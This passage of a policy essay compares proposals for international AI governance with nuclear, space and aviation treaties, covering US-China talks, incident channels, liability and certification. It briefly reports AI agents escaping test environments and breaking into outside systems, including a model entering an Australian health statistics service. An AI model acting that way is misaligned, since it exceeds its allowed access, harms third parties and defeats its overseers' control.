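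Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further proliferation. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from mutual restraint.

The dates fit this argument, but other agreements don't. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, when the Soviet Union could do far less damage to the United States than the United States could do to it. In 1959 both superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. Neither agreement restricted anything the superpowers badly wanted to keep. The NPT also required fairly little of them, since they kept their own weapons and the treaty mostly restricted other states.

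Mutual vulnerability explains the superpowers' later limits on their own missiles better than it explains the NPT. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on most of those limits between themselves, while China usually stayed out. This suggests that the United States and China could agree to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists well before they agree to limit each other.

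### Are the United States and China in the same position over AI?

The United States and China are exposed to some of the same accidents. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a case that CNN uncovered. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

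An AI accident could also escalate through a computer network. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) describes how an AI agent might break into an adversary's military communications systems. Some of these systems carry both conventional and nuclear messages, so the victim could mistake the break-in for the start of a nuclear attack. Al-Sayed adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some very serious non-nuclear attacks.

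The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agree that terrorists with AI, or an AI system out of anyone's control, would threaten both the United States and China. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and expect competition to prevent much cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, says both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally.

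The belief that a lead would not help seems to be missing with AI. By the late 1960s neither superpower could escape destruction by building more warheads, and both largely knew it. A somewhat better AI model is still somewhat more useful, as Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has been just as open about this. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports his view that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead. Bessent said that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". Baruch's offer had much the same weakness, since a rival had to accept rules that the leader had designed while still ahead.

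A closer race might make agreement easier, but it would not obviously be safer. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues find closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, because each has the most to gain from cutting corners. Kreps argues more optimistically in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of human-level AI could make relations between the powers more stable. The nuclear record gives this argument limited support. The superpowers did reach agreements after an arms race, but the race first led to the Cuban missile crisis.

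So the comparison holds for accidents and attacks by third parties, but not for the race itself. That is enough to support warnings and perhaps joint action against terrorists, but probably not limits on the two countries' own models.

### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

So far, states have mostly agreed to hold talks. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese spokesman said the US and Chinese presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

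At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips.

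Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. Neither country accepted a binding limit on its models, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

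The two governments published different wording. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes the Chinese version, which still uses the term "AI". The difference hardly matters by itself, but a treaty would need one definition of what it covers.

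The US government has also ruled out anything much more ambitious. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the US-China dialogue on superintelligence "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a November 2024 understanding, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

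How much further is unclear, because the account comes from a television interview with Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither would necessarily have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because a human analyst was involved from the start. A useful rule would have to specify what the human must check, and nobody has described how either country could confirm that the other follows it.

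Bessent said in the same interview that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How does the incident channel compare with nuclear accident warnings?

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it for two days, by which time detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Five months later the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the following month. The convention came about far faster than almost anything else in the nuclear regime, but only because of a disaster.

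The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The state involved must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and later adds details such as the likely cause, the weather and its radiation measurements. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's contact point is available around the clock.

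The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would do so voluntarily.

Officials more often compare the AI channel to Cold War crisis lines. Al-Sayed discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres send short messages in fixed formats, day and night. Their staff rarely have to decide what to report, because arms control agreements list the events that require a message. The arrangement has proved fairly durable. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

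| | Nuclear accident convention | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the warning** | The countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government | The other government |
| **What triggers it** | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety | Events listed in arms control agreements | Not public |
| **What the message contains** | Time, place and nature, then cause, weather and measurements | Details in a fixed format | Not public |
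| **How others might notice a missing warning** | Radiation detectors in other countries | Satellites and radars | A victim's own records, if it spots the intrusion |

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should follow a warning. It cites LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one country might misread a technical failure as an attack. The nuclear convention doesn't define its threshold in numbers either, so a channel with a vague threshold could still work. But the convention's drafters could at least list the relevant kinds of facility and measurements.

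A worse problem is that governments may not know about an AI incident. Soviet officials knew about Chernobyl because the state ran the plant, but some recent AI break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers the channel pointless unless each government also regulates its own companies.

The new channel also runs only to Beijing. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. Under a rule like the nuclear convention's, the United States would have had to warn Australia as soon as it knew of the incident, but the channel gives Australia no right to a warning.

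A convention open to all countries would fix this with little loss of secrecy, since a warning reveals much less than an inspection does. Military incidents would be the hardest to include, as with nuclear weapons, because governments would be reluctant to disclose, for example, that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led them to stop a foreign ship.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement that would include more than two countries. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), he warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks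 and beneficial use.

Most of this resembles the Outer Space Treaty's general principles, but independent checks are closer to the nuclear regime and will probably be the hardest part to agree on. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington would see outside inspectors as the global governance it rejects. States are more likely to agree to disclose incidents, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted the idea between themselves.

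The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, as well as the European and African Unions. But Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union unless the host invites it. These are two of the most important places for making AI chips.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. That order may make the compact easier to sign, but Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet applied to its own companies.

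### The states that make the chips

If a treaty relied on counting or withholding chips, as Belfield's would, the few places whose companies dominate the supply chain would need to take part. These places would bear much of the cost. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024. The Dutch government would reasonably want a say in which exports the treaty forbids, and some assurance that a rival would not take over the lost sales.

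Taiwan is a special case because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China would object to it signing. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, but the agency kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States. An AI agency could make a similar arrangement for Taiwanese chip factories if Beijing did not block it.

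The chip-making states may not keep their influence for long. In Shenzhen, Trump kept Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the best AI chip China may buy with a licence. But Bessent said in an interview that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as China tried to build its own chips, though he thinks China is "probably many years behind". If it catches up, a registry that left out Chinese factories would miss a large share of the world's chips. The chip-making states can therefore ask for more in return for their cooperation now than they could later.

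Countries that host large data centres would also have to join a registry, since a company can rent chips in a country where it owns none. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Under a treaty, the host country's officials could check who was renting the machines. Host countries would want something in return for doing these checks and for the business they turned away.

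### What would everyone else get?

Most countries make neither frontier models nor advanced chips, and more than a hundred were party to none of the main AI initiatives that the UN's Advisory Body examined. A regime that only restricted AI would offer these countries little. Chesterman writes that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind. About 750 million people lack a stable electricity supply, which limits what any AI treaty could do for them.

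The NPT promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and they have received some. The IAEA has trained doctors to treat cancer with radiation and helped farmers control pests by releasing sterilised insects. But its technical cooperation fund raises only about €100 million a year in voluntary contributions for around 150 countries and territories, or less than €700,000 each. Most members still have no nuclear power, though for many the main obstacle was the price of a reactor.

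The reward for joining also lost some of its value in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the NPT. Members that had given up nuclear weapons in return for this trade could see that an important enough country could get it without giving them up.

The Outer Space Treaty's phrase "the province of all mankind" was vaguer, because the treaty did not say who owed what to whom. A 1996 UN General Assembly declaration on the subject left states free to decide how they cooperate. Poorer countries have still benefited from free navigation signals, weather data, and satellite images after disasters. Most of this help came from governments that could provide it at little extra cost, and the treaty probably contributed little.

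The clearest guarantee in space came from the International Telecommunication Union. Satellites above the equator that keep pace with the Earth's rotation need separate positions and radio frequencies, and developing countries feared that the countries that launched first would take them all. In 1988 the union's members completed a plan that reserved at least one position for every member, whether or not it could launch a satellite. This is a more useful model for AI than either treaty's promise, because a government can tell whether it has received its share.

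An AI treaty could similarly reserve a share of computing time for countries without large data centres. A country that couldn't yet use its share might be allowed to rent it out. Members could also get early access to models that find software flaws, so that their hospitals and banks could fix those flaws before attackers found them.

AI is easier to share than reactors, because serving one more user costs little, but access to it is also easier to withdraw. If a country falls out with its reactor supplier, it keeps the reactor, though it may struggle to buy fuel. An AI company can close an account within minutes. A treaty would therefore have to protect countries from suddenly losing access, unless they had broken specific rules. It would also have to offer more than people can already buy, since in most countries anyone with an internet connection and a little money can use a good chatbot.

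China has been courting these countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation, according to NIPP, an American security think tank. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in July 2026. The number of partnerships is a poor measure of what those countries received, but it means a club of American allies would face competition for new members.

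### A small club or nearly everyone?

The best argument for a small club is that frontier AI development is concentrated in a few countries. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters. A treaty between those two would cover most frontier training, and two governments can negotiate faster than 190. They may also share sensitive information with each other that neither would give to a large organisation.

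But small clubs create resentment, and they can provoke rival clubs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave close allies nearly free access to AI chips, a large middle group limited access, and rivals almost none. According to NIPP, the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Although the administration was determined to stay ahead in AI, its Commerce Department also complained that the rule hurt diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries second-class status.

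Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, shows that a small club can attract many more members but can also prompt outsiders to form a rival. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, and an American company held about 61 per cent of the ownership. It later gave other members more influence and grew to more than 140 countries, which joined because it offered a service they wanted. The Soviet Union stayed out for decades and set up a competing organisation with its allies. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but two AI regimes could be more dangerous if each allowed what the other forbade.

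Near-universal membership also has advantages. As training methods improve, more countries will be able to produce models that only a few can produce now, and it's easier to bring in a country before it has something to give up. A company that disliked the rules would have fewer places to move to. Warnings would also reach more countries, which matters because an AI agent can break into a computer anywhere. But a larger membership would make decisions slower, and every additional member may gain a chance to block them, as states have done in the UN's space committee and at the NPT's review conferences.

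Drafters can reduce that problem by choosing carefully whose approval a treaty needs to take effect. The Outer Space Treaty required only five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The NPT needed the same three and forty others. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. The treaty worked reasonably well without them, although China is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design before then. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it, and thirty years later it has still not taken effect.

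An AI treaty could follow the NPT in starting with a few essential members and admitting everyone else later. Any limit on frontier training would have to include the United States and China from the start. A group without China could still control chip exports, but it could not stop Chinese companies from publishing a dangerous model's weights. The countries that make chips and those that host data centres would need to join before a registry could work, while a convention on incident warnings could be open to all from the first day.

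The NPT divides its members into two classes and closed the privileged one to latecomers. An AI treaty that gave countries different duties would look similar unless it based those duties on what each country does. It could require inspection of every training run above a certain size, wherever it took place. The heaviest duties would then fall first on the United States and China, and any country that began training frontier models later would take on the same duties.

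## What place would companies, scientists and the public have?

Governments paid for the atomic bomb and the first space rockets and decided how to use them. Contractors such as DuPont did much of the work, but they could not have sold bombs to customers of their choice. Frontier AI developers own their models and decide when to release them, so a treaty between governments would need a way to bind these companies.

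Space law had to deal with private business early on. In July 1962 NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States refused. They compromised on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space.

### How does a treaty reach a company?

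Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty binds only states, so governments pass its duties on to companies through national law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio transmissions. Von der Dunk writes that every national space law requires some kind of permission, whether called a licence, a permit or an approval, and attaches safety conditions to it.

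In January 2018 the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to approve them. Each satellite was smaller than a paperback, and the FCC had refused because it doubted that anyone could track objects that small. Swarm was still subject to American law despite launching from India, and it paid a penalty of $900,000, but nobody could bring the satellites back. A regulator could similarly fine an AI company for publishing a dangerous model's weights, but could not undo the release.

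The treaty also requires "continuing supervision", which officials can provide only if they understand what they are supervising. According to von der Dunk, the drafters expected governments to know more about space technology than any company would. He doubts that this is still true, now that the largest private operators can hire so many of the best engineers. The gap in expertise is at least as wide in AI. Chesterman notes that around 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago. A government that promised to supervise its AI developers would first have to recruit people who could do it.

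The nuclear regime also reaches companies through the state, since national law requires operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. The European Union is a partial exception, because the Euratom Treaty gives the European Commission its own nuclear inspectors and lets it punish companies directly. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months, after the firm failed to record enriched uranium that had gone to the United States. So states will sometimes let an international body act against a private firm, although these states already shared a court and a large body of law.

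### Which state would answer for an AI developer?

An AI company might have its headquarters in California and a research team in London, train a model in Norway, and run it on servers in Singapore. A customer in Brazil could then use the model to break into a hospital's computers in Kenya.

Article VI gives the duty to supervise to "the appropriate State", which it does not define. Von der Dunk explains that lawyers generally count two things as a state's national activities: what people do from its territory, and what its citizens and companies do anywhere. On that reading, five countries have some connection with the attack:

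| Country | Its connection | What it could realistically supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | The company's nationality and headquarters | Decisions to train and release a model |
| **United Kingdom** | Researchers work there | The London team's research and tests |
| **Norway** | The training run took place there | The size of the run, and whether anyone had approved it |
| **Singapore** | The servers are there | Security of the weights, and monitoring for misuse |
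| **Brazil** | The attacker is there | Prosecution of the attacker |

The space lawyer Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that when AI software is made for use in space, the developer's state is responsible, because only that state can supervise the developer. He recognises that several states could be responsible if engineers in different countries work on the same software.

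Space companies already answer to more than one government. Rocket Lab, an American company, needs approval from both the United States and New Zealand for its launches from New Zealand. A launch happens at one place and time, and both governments can review it beforehand. The imaginary AI model, however, passes through four countries over many months before it reaches the customer, and each government could assume that another had checked it.

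An AI treaty would need to name a lead state. The best candidate is probably the country where a company's managers decide what to train and release, since its government can stop both. The country that hosts the training should also have to confirm that the lead state has approved the run, because a company can move its headquarters more easily than a large data centre.

A company might also move to a country outside the treaty. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) says this is a remote possibility for rocket companies because of the likely political consequences. Moving would be more tempting for an AI company, which can rent chips abroad and serve its customers online. The rule on territory would still apply to a company that kept its chips or staff in a member state.

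Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to authorise and supervise private space activities, is least useful as a model for governing customers. Someone who watches satellite television has no control over the satellite, but someone who uses an AI model may be the one who decides to carry out an attack. If Brazil had to authorise and supervise every Brazilian with a chatbot account, it would need a licensing system for much of its population. Criminal law and extradition are better suited to dealing with users who commit attacks.

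### Who should pay for the damage?

The only claim a state has pursued under the Liability Convention arose when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. According to Canada's statement of claim, published in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet government had given no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. All but two of the fragments searchers recovered were radioactive, some lethally so.

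Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up but asked for only C$6.04 million. *After the Fall* explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and asked for no interest. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent. A Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981) that it was "the best deal we could get". The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability in the settlement.

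Canada had an unusually easy case. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs, and the convention did not require proof of carelessness. A hospital hit by an AI attack might not know which model the attacker had used, let alone which company or country to blame. It might also have trouble showing that its harm qualified, since the convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Canada had to argue that contaminated land counted as damaged property, and the hospital would have to stretch the definition further to include scrambled records.

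Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the company that operates a nuclear plant pays for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and they can sue directly instead of relying on their governments. In return, countries may limit how much the company owes. The company must have insurance or other funds to pay that amount.

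These conventions have gaps. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it paid nothing to other countries. Their liability limits can also be far too low. The updated Paris Convention requires operators to be liable for at least €700 million, but compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, dozens of times as much.

For most AI accidents, the nuclear method of making the operator pay first seems better. Victims would know to sue the company that runs the model, and insurers would have a reason to check its safeguards. After paying, the company could try to recover the money from a customer who had misused the model. This would not work well for open models, because the developer no longer controls them and the person running one may have no money.

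A state could pay for damage that exceeds an AI company's insurance. Under American space law, a launch company already has to insure itself up to a limit, and the government promises to cover claims above it, up to a second limit, if Congress provides the money. An AI treaty that made states pay foreign victims above a similar insurance limit would give finance ministries a reason to care how well their country supervised its developers, but also a reason to deny that a domestic model was involved. Compensation would also be of little use after a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

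### Certifying countries instead of companies

States could also check one another's supervision before anything goes wrong. This is the main idea of *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), two of whose twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies.

To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies that conduct them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for their chips, turn away unlicensed AI developers, and report customers training frontier models. The suggested threshold for training runs, 10²⁴ operations, is now far below the frontier, but under the proposal, regulators would be expected to adjust it.

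The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments, and can keep out a country's airlines if its government fails to meet the international standards. Under a similar system for AI, certified countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

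Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes that another will do it. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to withhold it. But if one important market left, others might follow, and the stronger agreement could fall apart.

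The scheme would protect trade secrets better than foreign inspection would, because a company would show its methods only to its own government. But relying on that government is also the scheme's main weakness. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections with the safety notice in a lift. A notice saying that the owner had inspected the lift would be less convincing than one saying that an outsider had. They use the remark to argue that small countries could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them, but it applies even more to the United States and China, which would be inspecting their own national champions.

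Import bans would also be difficult. Customs officers can identify an aircraft by its registration number, but they can't see which AI model helped design a car or wrote its software. The bans would probably work best against AI services sold directly to customers.

No such organisation exists, and it is unclear what one would certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions regulate much the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea define the models they cover by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold.

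ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding standards only for extreme risks that cross borders, such as loss of control over frontier AI systems, and would leave almost everything else to national governments. Its precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already rates countries on, for example, whether they have taken part in joint AI investigations or ruled on foreign AI providers since 2024. A bad rating has no automatic consequences, whereas foreign banks may become reluctant to deal with a country that the Financial Action Task Force puts on its money-laundering blacklist.

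Some political leaders want to go further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that the leaders want to share incident reports. These countries could start a certification scheme, which American and Chinese companies would find hard to ignore because of the EU's market.

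### Should governments and companies build AI together?

Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could form a single project with the leading Western companies. They would share the cost of enormous data centres and eventually move frontier training into them. He bases the idea on the F-35 fighter programme, to which allied governments contributed money in return for technology and contracts. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

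Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. He offers these rankings as his own judgements, to contribute to a debate.

The top score for peacefulness is the hardest to accept. Belfield excludes China from the partnership because he considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Although several democracies might restrain one another better than one government would restrain itself, China could easily see the partnership as an attempt by America's allies to monopolise the technology, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

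Partnership would also make governments part-owners of the companies they are supposed to supervise. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress, worried that the two roles conflicted, split it up in 1974.

### How much power do governments have over the companies now?

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). These powers work because companies want European customers, even though they train most of their frontier models elsewhere.

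The EU's AI law may soon be tested. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. But some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the EU can control what companies sell in Europe but has much less power over what they do before releasing it, when some of the most serious accidents could happen.

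Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company has asked for a rehearing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

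The dispute shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a leading AI company, though courts may limit how. It also shows a problem with copying Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The state that supervises a developer may also be a customer that wants fewer restrictions than the developer does. Space law has the same conflict of interest, since governments license the companies that launch their spy satellites.

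Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a government order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause does not bind Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

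The companies might instead regulate one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Their model is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency oversees it. An AI authority without that backing could do little if a member left.

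Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The Pentagon dispute makes that preference easier to understand. But private auditors can't seize chips or speak for the United States in a treaty, so they could do only part of the work of governing AI.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even without scientific certainty about the danger. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, and acknowledges that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires. Under this argument, a government could not treat AI safety as a matter for companies alone, but it is unclear which court would enforce the duty against the United States or China.

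### What can scientists contribute?

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. The Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between the two sides and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal underground nuclear tests without many foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

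AI has a group similar to the Pugwash physicists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. As Druzin and colleagues recount, its scientists concluded in March 2024 that avoiding global catastrophe required "decisive action". More than 100 AI experts have since pressed for independent oversight of the top companies, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). AI scientists may find it harder to speak freely than the Pugwash physicists did, because many of them work for these companies and may own shares in them.

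The UN's new scientific panel has a more official role. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise the evidence each year but don't prescribe policy. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

The UN panel's greater weakness is that it has no right to examine a model or demand a company's data. The IAEA's scientists can test samples that inspectors bring back from nuclear plants, while the panel depends largely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish. A treaty could give the panel, or a technical body working with it, confidential access to test results. This would probably strengthen the panel's independence more than another rule about membership would.

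### Should anyone except governments have a vote?

AI companies already have access to world leaders. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* shows the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a working lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026. Non-profits have some access too. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded, describes helping to lead a UN discussion. Formal seats would at least make such influence visible and give others a comparable chance to be heard.

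International bodies have long shared power with non-state members. Since 1919, each country in the International Labour Organization has sent four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each can vote independently. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies can't take over simply by joining in large numbers. They also mention Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board includes governments and companies.

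The best argument for giving companies a say in AI governance is that they know how their systems work. They may also be more willing to follow rules that they helped to write. The danger is regulatory capture, in which the industry gradually changes the rules to suit itself. The three or four companies with the most expertise would also have the most to gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

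It is also hard to decide who speaks for the public. Workers have unions, but more than a billion chatbot users have no organisation that could elect a delegate. Authoritarian governments might send loyal officials as supposed representatives of the public. The United States stayed out of the International Labour Organization from 1977 to 1980 partly because it thought communist states' worker and employer delegates were not independent of their governments.

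A reasonable compromise would be to let companies, independent scientists, unions and consumer groups help design tests and technical standards, but let only states vote on inspections and penalties. This would keep companies from judging their own cases, though governments could still favour companies from their own country. Perhaps a state should not vote when one of its own companies is involved.

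The public also needs rights that don't depend on having a delegate. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an agreement on environmental rights, lets ordinary people complain about a government to an international committee. In 2017 the committee found that Britain had not properly involved the German public in its decision to build a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, but the committee could not stop the project. An AI treaty could similarly let people complain if they are harmed by a model that a foreign government failed to supervise.

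Public campaigns helped to persuade 122 states to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A campaign for an AI treaty would have to win support in both the United States and China, and China does not allow its citizens to organise freely against government policy.

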